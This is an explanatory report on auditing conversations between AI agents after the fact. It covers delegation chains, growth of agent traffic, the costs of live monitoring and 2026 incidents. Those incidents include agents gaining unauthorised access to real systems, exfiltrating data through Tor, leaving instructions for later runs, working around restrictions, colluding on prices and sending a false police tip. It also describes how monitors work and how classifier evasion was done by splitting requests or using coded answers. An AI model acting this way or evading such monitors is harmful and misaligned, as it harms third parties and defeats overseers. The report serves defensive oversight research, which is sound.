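# Reviewing conversations between AI agents after the fact

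## What after-the-fact review of agent conversations means

After-the-fact review of agent conversations, also called retroactive auditing, means using the surviving records to reconstruct and judge what AI agents wrote to one another and what they did as a result. It is needed because AI agents now pass messages, files and instructions to other agents, usually without a person reading them at the time. When a payment turns out to be wrong or a confidential file is emailed to a stranger, someone has to go back to the records, if any exist.

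An agent here is a language model with software around it that lets it act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and repeats. A model that takes one prompt and returns one answer is not an agent because it has no loop. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, and to whom its actions ultimately trace back.

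### An order for 100 pumps

In a hypothetical purchase, a manager tells agent A to buy 100 pumps for at most $10,000. A hands the job to agent B and gives the budget as "about $10,000". B asks agent C, which belongs to a pump supplier, for a quote. C first asks agent D, at a shipping firm, for a delivery price, and D answers $2,000. C then quotes B $14,000 including delivery. B accepts, pays, and tells A that the order has been placed.

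| | From and to | Content | Who holds a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager to A | Buy 100 pumps, at most $10,000 | Buyer |
| 2 | A to B | Buy 100 pumps, about $10,000 | Buyer |
| 3 | B to C | Request for a quote | Buyer, supplier |
| 4 | C to D | Request for a delivery price | Supplier, shipping firm |
| 5 | D to C | $2,000 | Supplier, shipping firm |
| 6 | C to B | $14,000 delivered | Buyer, supplier |
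| 7 | B to C | Acceptance | Buyer, supplier |
| 8 | B to A | Order placed | Buyer |

A person wrote one of these eight messages and agents wrote the other seven. The buyer's company can see six of the eight, the supplier five and the shipping firm two, so no organisation has the whole exchange.

The company has overspent by $4,000, but it is hard to find a message that looks alarming by itself. A's record starts with a limit and ends with a success, and contains no price. B's record shows a purchase 40 per cent above an approximate budget. B should arguably have queried this, but it broke no limit that B had received. A reviewer has to compare the two records to see that the manager set a ceiling and the company exceeded it. Unless C itemised its quote, the buyer still cannot tell whether the supplier padded the delivery charge, because D's $2,000 is recorded in other firms' files.

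### The terms, applied to the order

A is an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task or hands out parts of it, and B is its subagent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built its research product this way, with a lead agent coordinating subagents that work in parallel. Reid and colleagues point out that one specification can run as many instances at once, each with its own context, and that each instance is then an agent in its own right. A and B could therefore be copies of the same model, and B would still not have seen the words "at most".

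A tool call is an agent's request to a program outside the model, such as a search, a change to a file or a payment. B's payment is the only step in the pump order that moved money. The record of a session can include many other steps. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a page of developer documentation, describes a recorded session in which an agent received a single request, started two subagents and finished in 97 seconds. The record contains 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The three agents processed 252,468 tokens (fragments of words), of which only 2,699 were output. Five of the ten tool calls only started subagents or waited for them, so a log of this kind lists handovers between agents alongside document lookups.

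People use "transcript" and "trace" in different ways. Anthropic's guide to testing agents uses both words for the complete record of one trial, including tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI uses "trace" for the record of one cycle of work, including the work of subagents. Reid and colleagues use "trace" for the record of a single agent's run and "system trace" for a record that joins several of these with the messages between them. In this report, a transcript is the ordered record of one agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, if it was kept, written reasoning. A trace is the set of linked records that follows one task across every agent and service that worked on it. The pump order therefore produces four transcripts, which form one trace if someone can link them.

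That trace includes the delegation chain, the sequence of handovers from the principal's instruction to the agent that finally acted (here, manager, A, B). Ordinary logs tend to lose this chain. According to a draft architecture at the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, existing mechanisms often capture isolated events, while an audit of agents has to link what the user intended, who delegated to whom, what each agent had authority to do, and what then happened. Subagents make this harder because many exist only for one small task, while their records last much longer.

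A transcript is evidence of what an agent wrote, which can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, and the only way to know whether it did is to look for a reservation in the database. B's "order placed" needs the same check against the supplier's order book and the bank. Agents can also converse without a chat window. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents improvised a message board out of a software-package store in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

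### Three settings

How much a reviewer can find out depends on whose agents were talking. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents in an exchange share.

In the simplest case, one organisation runs every agent, as with A and B. Their company decides what each may do, can switch on logging for both, and can read all the logs without asking anyone. This access doesn't guarantee a full picture, because the instructions and reasoning are spread across the agents' separate contexts until someone assembles them.

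The organisations that B and C belong to may know each other. Suppose the buyer and the supplier have a contract, or trade on a marketplace whose operator sets rules for both. Each firm governs its own agents and keeps its own logs, which by default it doesn't share with the other. The buyer's reviewer then depends on terms that the two firms agreed before the dispute. Even simple terms can help a lot. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about as their humans* describes a light-hearted case from September 2026, when 22 founders and investors had dinner in New York while 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. The organiser capped the chat at 30 minutes, banned links and restricted the agents to information their owners had cleared. A transcript survived, and the New York Times later read it.

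If B instead found C by searching the web, the two agents met on the open internet. Nobody there vouches for either agent or has the authority to issue identities to all agents, so one that behaves badly can come back under a new name. Reid and colleagues consider distrust the sensible default. A review may have to rely on the buyer's half of the conversation, with no one to ask for the other half.

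An organisation chooses the setting when it decides where to deploy an agent, but the agent can move to a different one during a task. If C sends B a link to an outside payment service and B follows it, B has left the marketplace and its rules, and the marketplace's records may end there.

The pump order is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Where agents did interact, it was mostly because coding tools started worker agents for parts of a job, or because office assistants used the same documents and calendars. Both cases belong to the single-organisation setting.

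### Watching live and looking back

Live monitoring means watching agents while they run, so that a person or a program can stop an action. After-the-fact review starts when the action is over, too late to block it, but it can still find faults to repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example of each, from the weeks after the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. For live monitoring, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For after-the-fact review, the company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. They found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant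 to contain it, to reach outside resources, but they did find several badly configured sandboxes that models had made use of. Anthropic also conceded that its monitoring had largely not covered evaluations. It had watched some high-risk ones live, and for the rest had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough evidence for that process to succeed, which the paper breaks down into five conditions (see *What a record must contain*). Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. In the pump order,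 an investigator who pulls the transcripts of A and B is auditing. If the company kept only A's, the system was not auditable on this point, however diligent the investigator.

Nian and colleagues go further and argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is true of accountability as they define it, but not of liability, since a contract may oblige the buyer to pay the $14,000 whether or not anyone can reconstruct how the order came about. Without records, though, the company can't tell whether it should change how A paraphrases instructions, limit the payments B can make alone, or stop A from accepting reports with no price in them.

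They also argue that later audit is necessary even when blocking works well, because a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. Blocking and audit can share machinery, since a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs is also a convenient place to record it.

### The argument for reviewable systems

The case for building agent systems with later review in mind has four premises and a conclusion.

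1. Exchanges between agents grow faster than the human attention available to read them. Reid and colleagues describe what happens to reviewers who fall behind: they over-trust the system, or they approve repeated requests without looking. This can happen inside one company even while most agents in the world still deal mainly with people one-on-one, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026. The figures on growth are in *Are agents talking to each other more than to people?*

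2. Live checks cannot catch everything. The premise is weaker than it may sound. A rule that compared B's payment with the manager's original ceiling would have stopped the pump order, provided that somebody had thought to write the rule and that the ceiling had reached the checker intact. How often such conditions fail is the business of *What live monitoring misses and what later review can add*.

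3. Some failures show only when someone reads several conversations together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that errors acceptable in isolation can compound across a network of agents, and that groups may develop capabilities or goals that belong to no single member. Reid and colleagues add harms with no decisive step at all, which emerge from many individually reasonable actions. The pump order is a mild instance, since two transcripts are enough to expose the overspend. Harder tests come in *Joining records across agents and organisations*, *Finding which agent caused an outcome* and *An investigation of 70,000 agent messages*.

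4. Nobody can recreate evidence that no system captured. A reviewer can gather what survives, Nian and colleagues write, but cannot add fields to a log afterwards or make an unprotected log trustworthy in retrospect. Their own experiments may look like an exception, because they could partly work out which agent had written which passage of a text after the logs were gone. The method relies, however, on a statistical signal that the system planted in the wording as the agents wrote, so somebody had prepared for the review after all. *What a record must contain* and *Keeping the records trustworthy* put this premise to the test.

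5. So the people who build and deploy agents must make them reviewable before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues make the same point about timing for agents on the open internet, where monitoring of whole populations is cheaper to set up while the setting is still forming and may later be impossible to add. The conclusion also needs the benefits to outweigh the costs, and one cost is privacy: Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with laws that tell organisations to hold as little personal data as possible, and they offer no worked-out remedy. The legal side is in *Who must keep records and who may inspect them*, and the verdict on the whole argument in *What the evidence supports*.

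There is a gap between the premises and the conclusion, because people who have too little attention to read agents' messages as they are sent will not have more of it a month later, when there are more messages to read. Review does have an advantage when it starts from a known bad outcome. An investigator who begins with a $14,000 payment can work backwards to a handful of transcripts and ignore the rest. That advantage disappears when nobody has complained and the task is to find out whether anything went wrong. Model reviewers, which are language models that read and label other agents' transcripts, then do most of the reading. The argument therefore depends on how well they do it, which *Searching very large sets of agent transcripts* examines.

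## Are agents talking to each other more than to people?

The case for reviewable systems starts with exchanges between agents multiplying faster than people can read them. Anthropic presents the stronger claim, that agents talk to each other more than to people, as a forecast. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) warned that exchange between agents "could plausibly exceed" both human conversation and conversation between people and agents before anyone knows how to make it go well. It also describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy.

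The claim is hard to test because the published figures mostly measure something else, such as page requests, tool calls, hours of running time or tokens. Some of them have grown enormously, but it takes some care to infer anything from them about messages between agents.

### Why the number of messages could grow quickly

A group of n agents has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in agents gives 110 times as many pairs. Most of these pairs never talk to each other. For example, if an orchestrator has nine subagents that report only to it, only nine of the 45 possible pairs talk.

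What counts as one message isn't always clear. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Those agents could form 990 pairs, but a forum post isn't addressed to one particular agent. It could count as one message, or as 44 if every other agent that could read it is a recipient.

Delegation gives a more useful formula. Suppose an orchestrator splits a task among b subagents, each of these splits its part among b more, and so on for d levels. The first level has b subagents, the second b², and the last b^d. If every subagent receives one instruction and returns one result, the number of messages between agents is

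2(b + b² + … + b^d).

With b = 4 and d = 2, a single human request produces 20 subagents and 40 agent messages. A third level raises the number of messages to 168. With two subagents and one level, as in the recorded OpenAI session described earlier, there are only four. Real counts will differ, since subagents may ask questions, fail or leave their results in a file, but the formula shows how strongly the total depends on depth.

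Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and found about four turns in a typical session. Each turn consists of a prompt and an answer, so a typical session has roughly eight messages between person and agent. If some sessions also contain one 40-message delegation of the kind described above, messages between agents outnumber those between people and agents once more than a fifth of sessions include one. A delegation to only two subagents adds four messages, so if that is typical, messages between agents remain the minority even when every session includes one. Judging the claim therefore requires some idea of how often and how deeply agents delegate, as well as how many agents there are.

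Whether people will want deep delegation depends partly on whether it works. In the security experiment, 45 coordinating agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the coordinating agents' finds were outside the directories the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. It nevertheless predicts that specialised, coordinating agents will become dominant.

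Its other experiments were less encouraging. When groups of up to 80 agents had to build a computer game together, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files substantially and got most of its changes accepted. So the ability to collaborate closely is recent, and part of the expected growth in agent conversation depends on it spreading to other models.

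### What the web-traffic figures count

The largest growth figure comes from *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) by HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites against bots. The report covers more than a quadrillion interactions on the company's customers' sites during 2025. Traffic from agents, which navigate pages, fill in forms and complete purchases, grew by 7,851 per cent over the year, to about 80 times its earlier level. All automated traffic together grew by 23.51 per cent and human traffic by 3.10 per cent, hence the claim that automated traffic is growing eight times as fast as human traffic.

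The 80-fold rise started from a very low level. Even in December 2025, agents accounted for only 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic. Crawlers that collect training data made up 74 per cent, and scrapers that fetch current information for AI products made up another 24 per cent. AI-driven traffic is only part of automated traffic, which also includes older kinds of bot.

HUMAN now publishes monthly figures, and they have been bumpy.

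| Month in 2026 | Agent traffic compared with the month before |
|---|---|
| May | Down for the two largest products |
| June | Up 14.8% |
| July | Down 3.8% |
| August | Up 27% |
| September | About 3 times as high |
| October | 2.6 times as high |

In May, PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported falls of 6.8 per cent for Perplexity's Comet browser and 9.2 per cent for OpenAI's Atlas, which together produced about two thirds of agent traffic. The June rise and July fall are in HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), and in August HUMAN Security recorded a new peak. Then Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse, book and buy. Rijo (2026), in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*, reports that October's total was roughly eight times August's, with Muse alone sending 59 per cent of the requests. (September's figure in the table follows from those two ratios.)

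Muse's launch explains most of the rise in traffic from August to October. Without Muse, October's traffic was still a little over three times August's. Because one launch can change the total this much, a growth rate from any one pair of months is a poor basis for a forecast.

Estimates of agent traffic vary between companies. Rijo notes that Muse made 72 per cent of daily agent requests in HUMAN's early observations, but 33 per cent of agentic browser requests in September data from DataDome, another bot-detection company. DataDome detected Muse only in the last nine days of that month. Both companies see their own customers' sites, which may not resemble the web as a whole.

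The other widely repeated figure comes from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites. Fortune (2026) gave the bot share of requests for web pages as 57.5 per cent in June, and PPC Land (2026) gave it as 57.4 per cent for the seven days to June 5. Fortune also reported that the security company Thales put the bot share at 53 per cent and found that bots became the majority in 2023, about three years earlier than Cloudflare's data indicate. According to Fortune, there is no standard way to measure bot traffic.

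Cloudflare has also added to the confusion between bots and agents. Its *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) announced that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold because more than half of internet traffic was now non-human. But in June, 52 per cent of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training, and over 36 per cent came from crawlers that mix search, training and agent use. A crawler that collects training data is a bot but not an agent, because it isn't planning and carrying out a task for a principal.

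### Why a page request is not a conversation

Bot traffic consists of automated requests to a server, whatever the purpose of the program sending them. An agent reading a website is a narrower case, in which a model decides which page to open next but normally gets the same page as any other visitor. When two agents converse, there is a model at both ends, and each message can change what the other agent does. If B looked up a pump price in an online catalogue, it would be reading, whereas its exchange with C was a conversation.

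Most of the agent traffic that HUMAN records appears to come from agents reading web pages. Rijo reports that in October, 85 per cent of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9 per cent reached checkout. An agent comparing prices across a few dozen shops can add hundreds of requests to the traffic count without communicating with another agent.

Traffic figures can also undercount conversation between agents. HUMAN and Cloudflare observe traffic to websites, but an orchestrator and 20 subagents running inside one company's systems can exchange their 40 messages without requesting a page. The traffic figures are therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the amount of conversation between agents, and they can't be converted into an estimate of it.

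Reid and colleagues observe that consumers' agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services. If the company also uses an agent to reply, what used to be a person talking to software becomes a conversation between two agents, perhaps without the consumer or the company realising it. HUMAN sorts requests by the page they reach, so a figure for visits to account pages wouldn't show which were conversations between agents.

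Counting messages directly would remove this problem but leave others. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it automatic requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. In a pricing game, agents that had lost every direct channel still colluded by matching one another's prices on a public listings board. A simple count would make the job queue look like a huge conversation and would show no messages in the price-fixing, which is the case a reviewer would care about.

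### What the AI companies' usage data show

Anthropic and OpenAI can see inside sessions, so their data come closer to answering this question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software uses Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, stopped to ask something or was interrupted by its user. The longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

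The study describes agents working in short bursts for people who are nearby, but it can't show how many of the calls went to other agents. Anthropic counts messaging other agents as a tool, but the study sorted calls by risk, autonomy and field of work, not by recipient. It also had to analyse each call in isolation, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. Human involvement doesn't rule out conversation between agents either, since a person may approve an orchestrator's plan and never see what the subagents write.

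The later study of Claude Code sessions found that each human prompt set off about ten actions by the agent and 2,400 words of output. Most of this imbalance comes from the agent reading files, editing code and running commands. Anthropic also sorted the sessions by main purpose, and orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines, together with software testing, made up 5 per cent of them. This is well short of the one-fifth threshold above, though it isn't quite the same quantity, because a session devoted to fixing a bug can also start subagents. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where one would expect agents to work with few people around. Its data end in April 2026.

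OpenAI's figures are newer and show a wide gap between the company and its customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the output of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, with that of ChatGPT. As of June 11, 2026, Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the two products' combined output tokens among OpenAI's own workers, 63.3 per cent among organisational customers and 16.5 per cent among individuals. Fewer than 1 per cent of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, so a very small group produced about a sixth of the individuals' tokens.

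Johnston and colleagues divide tokens by product, so the 63.3 per cent figure shows that, among these organisations, an agentic product now generates more text than a conversational one. It does not measure how much AI output agents address to one another, because a token that Codex writes may end up in a program, a command or a reply to the user.

The same paper measured how many agents people run at once. In the week before June 11, 67.4 per cent of organisational Codex users and 63.9 per cent of individual ones never had two running at the same time. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7 per cent never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at once at some point. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as running at the same time if their turns in separate threads overlapped for more than 30 seconds. These threads are largely independent workspaces, so five agents on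 unrelated jobs may have no reason to communicate.

Data on Claude Code users are similar. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by jellyfishresearch, found that 84 per cent ran only one or two agents at a time over a 30-day period, and 4.7 per cent reached four or more. The study could not detect whether a session had started subagents, which is a serious gap here because someone with a single window open may be running a dozen agents.

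OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does include subagents in its figures for agents running at the same time. It also reports that, before June 2026, the total running time of agents in the company's research organisation was still below the total of human working time. By mid-August the agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human one. For October, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May, with two thirds of researchers running four or more agents at their daily peak. (The August and October figures use different denominators, so the growth between them isn't simply 5.7 divided by 3.1.)

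This is the best evidence that the conditions for heavy exchange between agents already exist somewhere. But it measures time, and an agent that watches a training run for six hours adds six hours to the total and may send only one message at the end. OpenAI's researchers are also very unlike typical users, and usage is uneven even among them. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to OpenAI's later report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

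### Who the other party usually is

Outside the AI companies, the evidence suggests that agents mostly deal with people, as The Indian Express reported. When companies connect agents, the exchange is often brief. In some customer services, a router agent passes a query to a specialist agent. Reid and colleagues found that this is usually a single hand-off, with the whole context passed along and often only one agent active at a time. In the formula, the hand-off adds one or two agent messages to a customer conversation that may run to a dozen messages.

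Reid and colleagues consulted a small sample of firms that leaned towards marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. Some of these businesses have regulatory reasons to be cautious. Still, a $10 million funding call for work on multi-agent safety gave a similar description in June 2026, characterising most present cases as teams of agents run by a single actor. That description covers an orchestrator and its subagents, but not two companies' agents negotiating a contract.

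The most visible exception is Moltbook, an online forum that opened in January 2026 for agents to post and reply to one another while people watched. It soon listed more than a million agents, and screenshots of their discussions spread widely. The security company Wiz examined an exposed Moltbook database and found about 17,000 human owners behind some 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to a model, so a person could post as an agent with a simple script.

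Even when a model did write a post, its owner might have told it what to write, and readers couldn't tell this from the post alone. Moltbook does show that large numbers of agents can be put in one place and made to address each other in public. But it is weak evidence of how much they talk when nobody prompts them to, and the number of registered accounts is almost no evidence of that.

### Which version of the claim holds

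Measured by number of messages, the claim is true for some jobs. When an orchestrator splits a request among several subagents, the agents usually send one another more messages than they exchange with the person who made the request. The claim is unproven for AI use as a whole. The 40-to-1 example needs two full levels of delegation, and the public data don't show how common that is. Messages between agents may plausibly already be the majority at OpenAI, where most researchers now run several agents at a time, but probably not for the ordinary ChatGPT user.

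The claim is harder to defend if we count conversations, because an instruction followed by a result is closer to a function call than to a discussion. The two-level example contains 20 conversations between agents and one with a person only if each pairing of an agent with its subagent counts as a conversation. Anthropic says that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. If "talking" means exchanges between such peers, there is little evidence that agents do more of it with each other than with people.

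The token figures suggest that agentic products produce more text than chat products among organisational customers and at OpenAI, but they don't support a claim about agents writing to agents. Counted by organisation, the claim that agents talk to each other more than to people is false on present evidence, since most of the organisations Reid and colleagues consulted had agents but were not deliberately connecting them.

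The more modest claim that communication between agents is growing is much better supported. Use of agents is rising steeply, the heaviest users run more of them at once, and each added level of delegation multiplies the messages. The premise about reviewability depends only on this growth and on the limits of human reading, which are discussed in *What live monitoring misses and what later review can add*. A company with a hundred busy subagents has a review problem even if everyone else uses a single assistant.

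### What a direct measurement would require

A provider could start with one of its own products. Anthropic, for example, can link requests and follow a whole workflow in Claude Code, but not on its public API. For each session, the provider would need to label the sender and recipient of every message as a person, an agent or an ordinary program, then count the messages and tokens for each combination. Much of this work is mechanical, since starting a subagent already appears as a separate tool call in records such as the OpenAI session. The provider would have to include non-interactive runs, and it should publish the distribution as well as the average, because a few very heavy users could shift the total toward messages between agents even if most people's agents never talked to another agent.

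A count would also need rules for whether a forum post counts once or once per reader, and whether an automatic retry counts at all. These choices could change the answer. A file that one agent writes and another reads an hour later ought to count as an exchange, but a message log won't include it unless someone also tracks who opened the file.

Even a careful count of this kind would cover only one company's agents. When a conversation crosses company boundaries, the provider may see only its own side, and often can't tell whether the other side is a model or a person. An estimate for the whole economy would need comparable counts from several providers over the same period, plus a survey of organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines and don't report to any provider.

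## What live monitoring misses and what later review can add

A company doesn't need an exact count of its agents' messages to work out whether its staff could read them. If the agents send m messages a day, each message takes s seconds to read, and one reviewer can read for h hours a day, the company needs

ms / 3,600h

reviewers. Suppose that a hundred agents send 200 messages each, that a message takes 30 seconds, and that nobody can read carefully for more than six hours a day. The company then needs 28 people who do nothing else. Reading messages as they are sent would take more, because agents also work at night and their messages don't arrive evenly.

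Investigators already have to review very large sets of transcripts. After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to review 122 test runs. The runs contained over 212,000 messages, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. At 30 seconds per message, reading them would take one person about 294 six-hour days. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger search, which would take about 5,000 people a year at one minute per transcript.

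People can't read everything, either live or later, so software has to choose what they see, and even that selection can be too much for them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares the problem with computer security, where analysts get thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent report burnout. Agents' conduct can be harder to judge than a network alert. If a bank's agent turns down a customer, the reviewer has to know enough about banking to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

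### What each can see and do

A check that blocks actions has to run before the tool call, using only what has happened so far. When B is about to pay for the pumps, the check has access to the price and B's own instruction, but not to the manager's ceiling unless it was passed along with the task. A later reviewer knows that the company overspent, can read both agents' transcripts, can ask the supplier for its records, and can return a month later with a different question, but the payment has already gone through.

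Much of what companies call live monitoring falls between these two. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. The first uses activation probes, classifiers that need little compute and check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, flagged traffic and a random 5 per cent of the rest go to a reviewer model, and suspicious cases then go to an investigating agent that can read the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs before alerting a person.

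NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that in the most advanced training runs and in internal use of Codex, the reviewer model checks at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can make many tool calls in one turn, so a check at the end can stop what comes next but can only review the earlier calls shortly after they happen.

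### The cost of live checks

Srikumar and Nguyen also cite a finding that live checks can raise the cost of running a model by over 20 per cent. The figure comes from the first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, models trained to detect attempts to get dangerous weapons information out of Claude. That version added 23 per cent, but the figure is now out of date.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need. The researchers started with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which used about 50 per cent more compute than the old system. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it that used about a third as much. The smaller classifier read all the traffic and passed on roughly 10 per cent, so it accounted for 77 per cent of the total compute. Finally, they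 replaced it with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The finished system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the classifier they started with. Srikumar and Nguyen put the new overhead at about 1 per cent, which is consistent with these figures: the old system's 23 per cent overhead, times 1.5 and divided by 40, is 0.9 per cent.

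The one per cent figure is for classifiers that look for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and read one exchange at a time, so it doesn't apply to monitoring agents in general. Checking whether B kept to the manager's budget would require A's transcript too. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company renting a model over the internet normally doesn't have. Srikumar and Nguyen think the cost of storing every tool call and reasoning step would make it impractical for a bank to log everything.

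In the same research, attackers had got past the old system by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in a code that made sense only when read with the request. Reading requests and answers together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attempts, though the counts were small (13 weaknesses and two, respectively). When several agents share a task, the pieces can be in different transcripts, and a classifier that reads one exchange at a time won't put them together.

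### Failures that no single conversation shows

In the pump order, one agent passed on a maximum as an approximate figure. Suppose that each handover preserves such a limit 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. After ten handovers, the limit would still be intact in about 82 per cent of tasks (0.98¹⁰) and lost in nearly one in five. Yet a reviewer who looked at a single handover would find nothing wrong 49 times out of 50. A live check can catch the loss only if it compares every later instruction with the first one.

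Agents can also confirm one another's mistakes. For example, agent A might guess that a supplier has passed a safety inspection and write this in a shared file. Agent B repeats it in a report, and A later reads the report and takes it as confirmation. Each transcript shows an agent relying on a source, which looks like good practice. Someone has to read both transcripts in chronological order to discover that the only source is A's guess.

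AISI's *Incident Report* describes a less innocent case of agents influencing one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found the messages and used them. A reviewer who had only a later run would see an agent following instructions from the internet, and would need the earlier run to learn that another test agent had written them.

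Agents working in parallel may do the same thing without ever communicating, especially if they are copies of one model with the same instructions. The Next Web reports that in Anthropic's security tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company's website in four separate runs. Small actions can also add up. One agent retrying a failed request may have no noticeable effect on a website, but 500 agents retrying together could take it offline, even though each transcript would contain only a few requests.

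A live monitor could in principle watch for all of this, if it followed every agent at once and somebody had described the pattern in advance. Later review doesn't require that description, because a reviewer can notice something odd in one transcript and then search all the others for it.

### How long detection took

The incidents of 2026 show how much detection times vary.

| Case | Time until the agents' operator noticed | How |
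|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, September | 15 minutes | Live monitoring of behaviour |
| AISI security tests, July | About three days | Alert about network traffic |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | About a week | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal, June | Up to 54 days | Review of past runs |
| Claude and Philadelphia police, July | 72 days | Anthropic's examination of its own tests |
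| Anthropic security tests, from April | Up to about three months | Review of past transcripts |

AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but its agents had begun taking unsanctioned actions on July 25, days before the alert. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts that hour with the twelve weeks it took for the Australian government to hear about the Medicare breach, a figure counted from the breach itself. AISI's alert came on the morning of July 28, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and shut down all the runs. Their later review of the full set, using automated scanning and expert reading, established how far the activity had spread, finding 19 unsanctioned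 actions in ten runs.

In the Australian case, both discovery and notification were slow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in California). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports the company's explanation that it was validating and investigating the facts during those four weeks. The agency, which hadn't detected the breach itself, received the email in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later.

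*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9, sorts Claude's unintended actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

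The best-known case is a false tip about an unsolved murder, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police website on July 18 while carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They hadn't noticed the tip themselves, because the website had marked it as spam and it never reached an investigator.

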